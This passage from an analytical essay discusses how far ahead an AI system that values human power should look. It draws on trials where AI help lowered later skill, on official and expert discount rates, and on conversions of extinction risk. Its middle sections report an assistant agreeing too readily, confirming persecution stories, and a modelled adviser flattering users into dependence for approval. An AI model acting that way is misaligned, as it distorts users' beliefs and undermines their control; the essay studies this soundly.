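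One possible solution is to use longer steps. Heitzig and Potham suggest a hierarchical system that plans with coarser states and actions, which might make longer steps possible. But a hierarchical system doesn't necessarily plan further ahead. Matthews and colleagues' method uses a controller that directs a lower-level policy, and changing the controller's discount factor had little effect on the results. Even with a controller discount factor close to 0.99, the method outperformed PPO with a discount factor of 0.9995. They conclude that the method's advantage comes from better exploration, not from longer-term reasoning.

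A designer could also train with the discount factor that works best and then judge the resulting policies with the factor they believe is right. This would show how much the training factor worsens the policies by the designer's own standard, but it wouldn't make the system farsighted.

### Trials in which help now lowered performance later

The clearest evidence that assistance can reduce later ability comes from a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, reported by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. In each session, students practised mathematics problems and then took an exam without any help. During practice, one group could use GPT Base, a chat interface to GPT-4. Another could use GPT Tutor, a version instructed to give hints rather than answers and supplied with teachers' guidance on each problem.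 A control group had only its books and notes.

| Group | Practice score compared with control | Unaided exam score compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

GPT Tutor helped students more during practice than GPT Base did and largely avoided the later loss on the unaided exam. A better design can therefore sometimes remove the conflict between assistance and investment. A system that can choose between the two tutors should prefer GPT Tutor at every discount factor. However, GPT Tutor produced no clear gain on the unaided exam, so it was better assistance without being much of an investment in what students could later do alone.

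Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar loss among programmers. They asked 52 people, most of them junior software engineers, to complete tasks with a Python library they didn't know. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on the library without help. The group with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the other group 67 per cent.

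On average, the assistant didn't speed people up by a statistically significant amount. If so, there was no clear immediate gain to set against the loss, and even a system with a very high discount rate would have little reason to offer this kind of help to someone who wants to learn the library. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations did much better on the quiz than those who handed it the task. But they chose this approach themselves, so they may just have been more motivated. The school experiment is stronger evidence about design because it assigned students to different versions of the assistant.

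Random assignment makes it likely that the assistants caused the differences in both trials. But the tests came soon after the help, so the trials don't show how long the loss lasts. A test score is also only a proxy for power. Someone who can't solve an equation unaided may still have all the options they had before, and someone who scores well may have no opportunity to use the skill.

### A break-even factor from the school experiment

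Suppose, purely for illustration, that a student has GPT Base for a year and then loses access to it. The number of goals the student can attain rises and falls in proportion to the scores, by 48 per cent during that year and by −17 per cent afterwards. If the disempowerment cost without any help is 1 a year and η is 1, then:

- Help lowers the cost in the first year from 1 to 1/1.48, a gain of 0.324.
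- The lost skill raises the cost in each later year from 1 to 1/0.83, a loss of 0.205.

If the loss is permanent, its discounted total is 0.205 × γ_r/(1 − γ_r). This total equals the gain when γ_r = 0.61, so the system should offer the help only when γ_r is lower than that. If the loss is temporary, the threshold is higher.

| How long the loss lasts after the help ends | Help scores higher if γ_r per year is | Equivalent discount rate |
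|---|---|---|
| 1 year | At any value up to 1 | Any |
| 2 years | Below 0.85 | Above 16% |
| 3 years | Below 0.71 | Above 34% |
| Permanently | Below 0.61 | Above 49% |

At any discount rate from 0 to 3 per cent, the system should offer the help if the loss lasts one year and refuse it if the loss lasts two. For this decision, finding out how long lost skills take to recover would therefore be far more useful than refining γ_r.

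The threshold also depends on how scores translate into power. If a score instead represents the probability that the student attains each goal, a change in score has a squared effect when ζ = 2. The threshold then falls from 0.85 to 0.71 for a two-year loss and from 0.61 to 0.55 for a permanent one. The conclusion for rates between 0 and 3 per cent doesn't change.

The student might also keep the assistant indefinitely. The lost skill then matters only if the assistant becomes unavailable, for example because the school stops paying for it. Suppose the assistant has a fixed probability each year of becoming permanently unavailable, and the student never regains the skill. With the same figures, refusing GPT Base scores higher only if that probability is more than about 1.6 times the discount rate, or about 1.6 per cent a year at a discount rate of 1 per cent.

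### What conversations with a deployed assistant show

Records from a deployed assistant cover whatever people use it for, including decisions about their relationships and health, whereas trials test a few tasks that researchers have chosen. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic.

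The researchers looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. A smaller Claude model first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. Both steps used automated tools that let the researchers study patterns without reading users' conversations.

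The most common severe problem was the potential to distort someone's view of reality, found in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. It usually arose because the assistant agreed too readily with what the user already believed, and the assistant sometimes confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. The other two kinds of severe potential were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

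Rates of moderate or severe potential were about 8 per cent for relationships and lifestyle and about 5 per cent for healthcare and wellness, but below 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred, and in 0.048 per cent of conversations they found evidence that someone had adopted a distorted belief. In another 0.018 per cent, they found evidence that someone had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a partner a message the assistant had written and regretting it immediately. Such harm is probably more common than these figures suggest, because people who regret following advice may never return to the same conversation to report it.

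The rates of potential harm could be wrong in either direction. The larger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time, but on a four-level scale, a moderate case could still be rated severe. When a problem is this rare, even a low error rate can distort the estimate. If the model wrongly rated one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, these errors would account for about two thirds of the 0.076 per cent. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

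Their idea of empowerment also differs from Heitzig and Potham's idea of human power, because it concerns how well someone understands and acts in their situation, not how many goals they can attain. They count losing a skill as disempowering only if people need that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values, and give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. A system that raises long-term human power would give that skill at least a little weight, in case GPS fails. The programmers who scored lower on the quiz might not count as disempowered under this study's definition.

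### User ratings and the patience of an adviser

Sharma and colleagues applied the same classification to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of positive ratings than average. The share was also above average when users had adopted distorted beliefs, perhaps because they hadn't noticed. It was well below average when users showed signs, often including regret, that they had acted or judged against their own values.

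In these rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase might come from changes in the assistant, in who leaves ratings, or in how much users confide. People who rate conversations aren't a random sample of users.

A rating records what someone thinks at the time, so an assistant trained only to earn good ratings would have no direct reason to protect people's later control. In this respect it would resemble a system with γ_r = 0. But making such an assistant more patient could make matters worse. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, shows this in a formal model of an adviser that earns approval in each round of conversation. The share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice changes from round to round:

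next reliance = (1 − decay) × reliance + cultivation × (1 − reliance)

Flattering or habit-forming messages have high cultivation. If reliance starts at zero and doesn't decay, and each message has a cultivation of 0.1, the person follows the advice 65 per cent of the time after ten messages.

Building reliance sets the adviser back at first and benefits it in later rounds, so it is worthwhile only if the adviser is patient enough and expects the relationship to last. In one of Oberman's examples, the best strategy includes building reliance when a session has 16 rounds but not when it has 15. Erasing the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive to build reliance.

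An adviser that values approval becomes more likely to make people dependent as it gives more weight to the future, whereas a system that values human power has more reason to avoid dependence, provided it measures power correctly and expects that people may one day have to manage without it. A designer who raises the discount factor without checking what the system measures could therefore cause the harm they hoped to prevent.

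Oberman's result is a theorem about a simplified adviser, and some evidence suggests that current training doesn't push strongly in this direction. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test prompts that invited disempowering answers. They generated several responses to each prompt and used a preference model to choose among them. Companies use these models in training to predict which response people would prefer. The model's choices didn't change the share of disempowering responses much.

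### Measuring power over years

The longest of these records covers about a year, and it compares different conversations from month to month instead of following the same people. The discount rate matters over much longer periods. Sharma and colleagues suggest that small distortions could compound, because people who act on false beliefs or values that aren't their own end up in situations that suit them less. Single conversations can't show whether this happens.

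Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a measure that a company could track over time. It divides people's use of a system into periods of equal length and needs two figures: the share p of periods in which people attain the goal they were pursuing, and the share q of all possible goals that a period satisfies on average, whether or not anyone was pursuing them. From these it calculates:

p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

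The result is the minimum number of bits an observer could learn about what people were trying to do from what happened. If there are 16 possible goals and a period satisfies one of them on average, q is 1/16. The minimum is then 3.1 bits if people attain their goals 90 per cent of the time, and 1.5 bits if they succeed 60 per cent of the time.

The formula does not measure human power itself. It gives a positive result even when people succeed less often than chance, so a company would have to check that p is larger than q. The company would also need to know which goal each person was pursuing, and Heitzig and Potham designed their system to work without this information.

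A more serious problem is that people can succeed more often with the assistant while losing the ability to manage alone. In the school experiment, GPT Base would have looked like a clear success if judged only by practice scores. To detect such losses, a company would have to include some periods without the assistant, as the unaided exam did, and return to the same people year after year.

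## Expert surveys and official discount rates

A designer who needs a value for γ_r could start from the discount rates that economists recommend and governments use. But those rates apply to consumption, and they combine several reasons for discounting, some of which L already accounts for.

### What economists and philosophers recommend

Drupp, Freeman and colleagues surveyed more than 200 experts on the long-term discount rate for risk-free public projects in *Discounting Disentangled* (2018). They asked for a recommended rate and its components, including pure time preference. According to an earlier version of the paper, which covers 197 experts, the survey separated forecasts of interest rates from recommendations. The distinction is useful because someone can expect markets to pay 2 per cent and still think that governments should discount at 1 per cent.

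A passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How much do the experts wish to discount the future by?* (2018) reports that experts' most common answer for the rate of pure time preference was zero, with a median of 0.5 per cent and a mean of 1.1 per cent. A designer's choice among these figures greatly changes the weight given to later human power.

| Figure from the survey | Pure rate | Weight in 100 years | Weight in 500 years |
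|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Median | 0.5% | 61% | 8% |
| Mean | 1.1% | 33% | 0.4% |

The mean is so far above the median because some experts gave much higher rates than the rest. If a designer tries to be fair to everyone by averaging the experts' weights instead of their rates, the most patient expert largely decides how much the distant future counts. Suppose three experts recommend 0, 0.5 and 2.8 per cent, which gives the same median and mean as the survey. Averaging their weights gives power in 500 years a weight of 36 per cent, over nine tenths of which comes from the expert who doesn't discount at all. This kind of averaging made sense for an uncertain extinction risk because survival would gradually show which estimate was right, but no later evidence of that kind will settle a disagreement about values.

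The experts agreed much more about the overall rate. In a working-paper version of *Discounting Disentangled*, the mean recommendation was 2.27 per cent and answers ranged from 0 to 10 per cent. Yet more than three quarters of the experts found the median of 2 per cent acceptable, and over 90 per cent accepted a rate between 1 and 3 per cent. Some of this consensus comes from asking what rates are acceptable, because experts who recommend different rates can still accept the same one.

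Philosophers gave a similar answer. Nesje, Drupp and Freeman (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, found strong support among them for a rate of 2 per cent. The sample was small, with 29 philosophers who had expertise in discounting, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*. The philosophers differed over how the ethics of future welfare should enter climate policy. One thought it acceptable, and sometimes required, to give more weight to people who are "nearer and dearer to us".

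### What agreement on 2 per cent leaves open

Two people can agree on a 2 per cent discount rate for consumption but disagree about pure time preference. Suppose both expect consumption to grow by 1.5 per cent a year. One has no time preference and a curvature of 1.33, and the other has a time preference of 1.1 per cent and a curvature of 0.6. The Ramsey rule gives both a rate of 2 per cent, so they would make the same decision about a railway. In an objective for human power, η replaces the growth term, so the first person would give power in 100 years its full weight, while the second would give it a third.

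Drupp and colleagues found that most experts do not follow the simple Ramsey rule when they recommend a discount rate, so a designer can't recover each expert's time preference by subtracting a growth term from the recommended rate.

The experts were also considering public projects and climate policy, where it is reasonable to ask whether an extra pound matters less to richer people. Accepting 2 per cent there doesn't commit anyone to the view that losing control over one's life matters less if it happens later. Someone who agrees with Sen that wealth can't make up for a loss of liberty could discount the benefits of roads at 2 per cent without discounting rights at all.

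### How the British government builds its rate

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013) is the British government's manual for appraising public spending. The Treasury last changed its approach to discounting on 28 October 2026, when it cut the headline rate from 3.5 per cent to 3 per cent, as an independent review by Freeman and Groom, *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), had recommended. According to the University of York (2026), ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part, and they will review the rate every five years.

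The table compares the components in the earlier guidance, HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), with those that the review proposed.

| Component | Guidance of February 2026 | Review of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Curvature × growth | 1 × 2% = 2% | 1.25 × 1.5% = 1.875% |
| Adjustment for rare disasters | None | −0.5% |
| L | 1% for catastrophic risk | 1% for risk that moves with the economy |
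| Total | 3.5% | 3% (rounded up from 2.875%) |

The L in this table is the Treasury's symbol and has nothing to do with long-term power.

The February guidance sets time preference at 0.5 per cent, the middle of a plausible range of 0 to 1 per cent. Freeman and Groom kept that value based on expert opinion and the best available evidence, although they concede that good estimates of social preferences are scarce. The research centre CETEx recommended zero instead, arguing that any higher value favours present generations' consumption in a way that is hard to justify morally.

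The official value and the survey median are both 0.5 per cent, but neither independently confirms the other. Freeman and Groom wrote the economists' survey with two others, and also co-wrote the 2018 report from which the Treasury took its plausible range.

The review changed the growth term because British consumption per person has grown more slowly than the old guidance assumed. Freeman and Groom also ran a new survey of stakeholders, and many respondents expected growth to fall from 1.5 to 1 per cent over the next century. Their Ramsey rule calculation gave a risk-free rate of 1.875 per cent. They settled on 2 per cent after comparing this result with their survey, international guidelines and the yield on inflation-linked government bonds, which was slightly over 2 per cent.

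### Catastrophes in the official rate

It would be a serious mistake to copy the yearly figure of 1 per cent for catastrophic risk into γ_r as a hazard rate. The February guidance uses it to cover disruptions such as natural disasters, along with a small premium for projects whose benefits rise and fall with incomes. According to Freeman and Groom, the figure mixed existential risk, individual mortality and obsolescence in unspecified proportions.

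They kept the number but gave it a different meaning. It now adjusts for an average public project bringing the largest benefits when people are already well off and so need them least. They would leave individual deaths out of the rate and count obsolescence as a reduction in a project's expected benefits.

Their adjustment for rare disasters lowers the discount rate, whereas an extinction hazard raises it. If a severe slump might make people poorer, saving for them becomes more valuable. An AI system's world model therefore has to distinguish these two kinds of catastrophe.

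Freeman and Groom recommend a discount rate of 1.5 per cent, instead of 3, for projects that pay off mainly in bad times, such as pandemic preparedness. Both rates decline over longer periods. Under their schedules, a benefit 100 years away counts for 34 per cent as much as the same benefit today if it comes from one of these projects, and 7.8 per cent if it comes from an ordinary one. A legal right to overrule an AI system would probably qualify for the lower rate.

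The 0.5 per cent for pure time preference is the only component in the review with a direct counterpart in γ_r. The growth term, the disaster adjustment and the risk premium all depend on how well off people will be when a benefit arrives, which L already includes through η when ρ = 1.

The old guidance set a precedent for removing the growth term by discounting effects on health and life at 1.5 per cent, because an extra year of life does not become less valuable as people get richer. Freeman and Groom would abolish this separate rate and let the value of health rise over time instead. If that value rises by about 2 per cent a year, the results barely change. Freeman and Groom recommend treating environmental scarcity the same way, so that the discount rate covers only timing and risk.

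### Official tests for very long horizons

The February guidance also told officials to recalculate projects lasting more than 50 years without pure time preference. It cited the Stern Review's ethical objection to applying it to large, irreversible transfers of wealth from the future to the present. Leaving out pure time preference raises the weight of a benefit in 100 years from about 5.1 to 7.7 per cent.

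Freeman and Groom recommend dropping this test, because a present value should express the Treasury's single best view of social welfare. They would instead publish a project's undiscounted benefits over time, so that people could discuss fairness separately. A designer could do the same for an AI system by publishing the system's forecast of how much power people will have in each decade under each plan. If a plan scored well only because γ_r had shrunk a large loss in the next century, the forecast would show the loss at full size.

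Beyond 125 years, the review gives no standard rate, since small errors compound too much over such periods. It recommends an explicit analysis of welfare instead, as it does for projects that transform the economy. Long-term power L is already an analysis of this kind, but its designer still has to choose γ_r. In a passage about environmental losses, Freeman and Groom add that "real options" methods, which assign a value to keeping a choice open while people learn more, handle irreversible outcomes better than discounting does. For an AI system, this would mean directly evaluating the ability to reverse a decision, which a lower discount rate does only indirectly.

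### From a risk per century to a yearly hazard

Since the official rates contain no separate figure for human extinction, a designer has to obtain one from forecasts. Forecasters often give a probability for a long period, while γ_r needs a yearly rate. If the risk is constant and the probability of extinction within T years is R, then:

yearly hazard = −ln(1 − R) / T

A risk of 1 in 6 per century, for example, corresponds to about 0.18 per cent a year. The risks per century in the table below are assumptions chosen to show a wide range, not survey results.

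| Risk per century | Yearly hazard | Chance of surviving 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 95% |
| 5% | 0.05% | 77% |
| 1 in 6 | 0.18% | 40% |
| 1 in 2 | 0.69% | 3% |

The yearly hazard implied by a survey answer depends on the period the question covered. An answer of 5 per cent implies a yearly hazard of 0.051 per cent if the question was about the next 100 years, but 0.069 per cent if it was about the 74 years from 2026 to 2100. If the question set no time limit, the answer can't be converted to a yearly hazard.

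How a survey defines an outcome can matter more than the dates it uses. If a forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance of either extinction or permanent disempowerment this century, split equally between the two, treating the whole 10 per cent as extinction gives a hazard of 0.105 per cent a year, roughly double the correct extinction hazard.

A survey question that covers only extinction caused by AI leaves out other causes, so the estimate understates the total risk. It also isolates the risk that an AI system is most likely to affect, so the estimate belongs in the world model and not in γ_r.

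The estimated hazard also depends on how forecasts are combined. If nine forecasters answer 1 per cent and a tenth answers 50 per cent, the median is 1 per cent and the mean is 5.9 per cent, so if the mean is used, one person's answer makes the hazard about six times as high.

Finally, an estimate of total risk for the century does not show how that risk is spread over time. If a risk of 1 in 6 is confined to the next 50 years, humanity has an 83 per cent chance of surviving for 500 years. If the same risk recurs every century, the chance is 40 per cent. A single γ_r can represent the recurring risk but not the temporary one.

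### Forecasts and value judgements

Asking experts about the risk of extinction makes sense because the question has a true answer, even if nobody knows it. Experts may have evidence about pathogens, weapons or AI systems that a designer lacks, and researchers can check how accurately the same people predict events over shorter periods. These checks are imperfect, since someone who forecasts next year's elections well may be bad at estimating an unprecedented risk. But new evidence can still show that one estimate was better than another.

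No observation would show whether the right rate of pure time preference is zero or 0.5 per cent. The economists seem to have partly recognised this, since in the passage quoted by Marginal Revolution they gave more weight to normative than to positive issues when recommending a rate. Their answers can still help a designer, because people who have studied the subject for years may know objections that the designer has missed. If many of them reject a rate, the designer has a reason to look for a mistake, but then has to judge their arguments rather than simply adopt the median.

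A designer could also treat the survey as a vote. This would prevent one company from imposing its own view, but 200 economists have no obvious authority to decide how much other people's control should count.

### Low, middle and high values

The low setting below combines no time preference with an extinction risk of 1 per cent per century. The middle setting uses the economists' median time preference of 0.5 per cent and a risk of 5 per cent per century, and the high setting uses their mean of 1.1 per cent and a risk of 1 in 6. All three assume that the AI system can't change the risk. The British headline rate appears for comparison, although most of it should not be included in γ_r.

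The last three columns apply the break-even model to the carpenter, with one-year steps and η = 1. The system can add one bit to her power now or three bits after a wait.

| Setting | Discount rate per year | γ_r | Half-life | Longest acceptable wait | 10-year project | 50-year project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.01% | 0.9999 | 6,900 years | About 5,600 years | Invest | Invest |
| Middle | 0.55% | 0.9945 | 126 years | 101 years | Invest | Invest |
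| High | 1.28% | 0.9873 | 54 years | 43 years | Invest | Help now |
| British headline rate | 3% | 0.9709 | 23 years | 18 years | Invest | Help now |

The system would invest in the ten-year project in every setting, because it would help now only at a discount rate above 5.6 per cent. In the high setting, it would narrowly reject the 50-year project and help her now. Time preference alone would allow a wait of just under 51 years, but the risk of extinction reduces this to less than 50 years.
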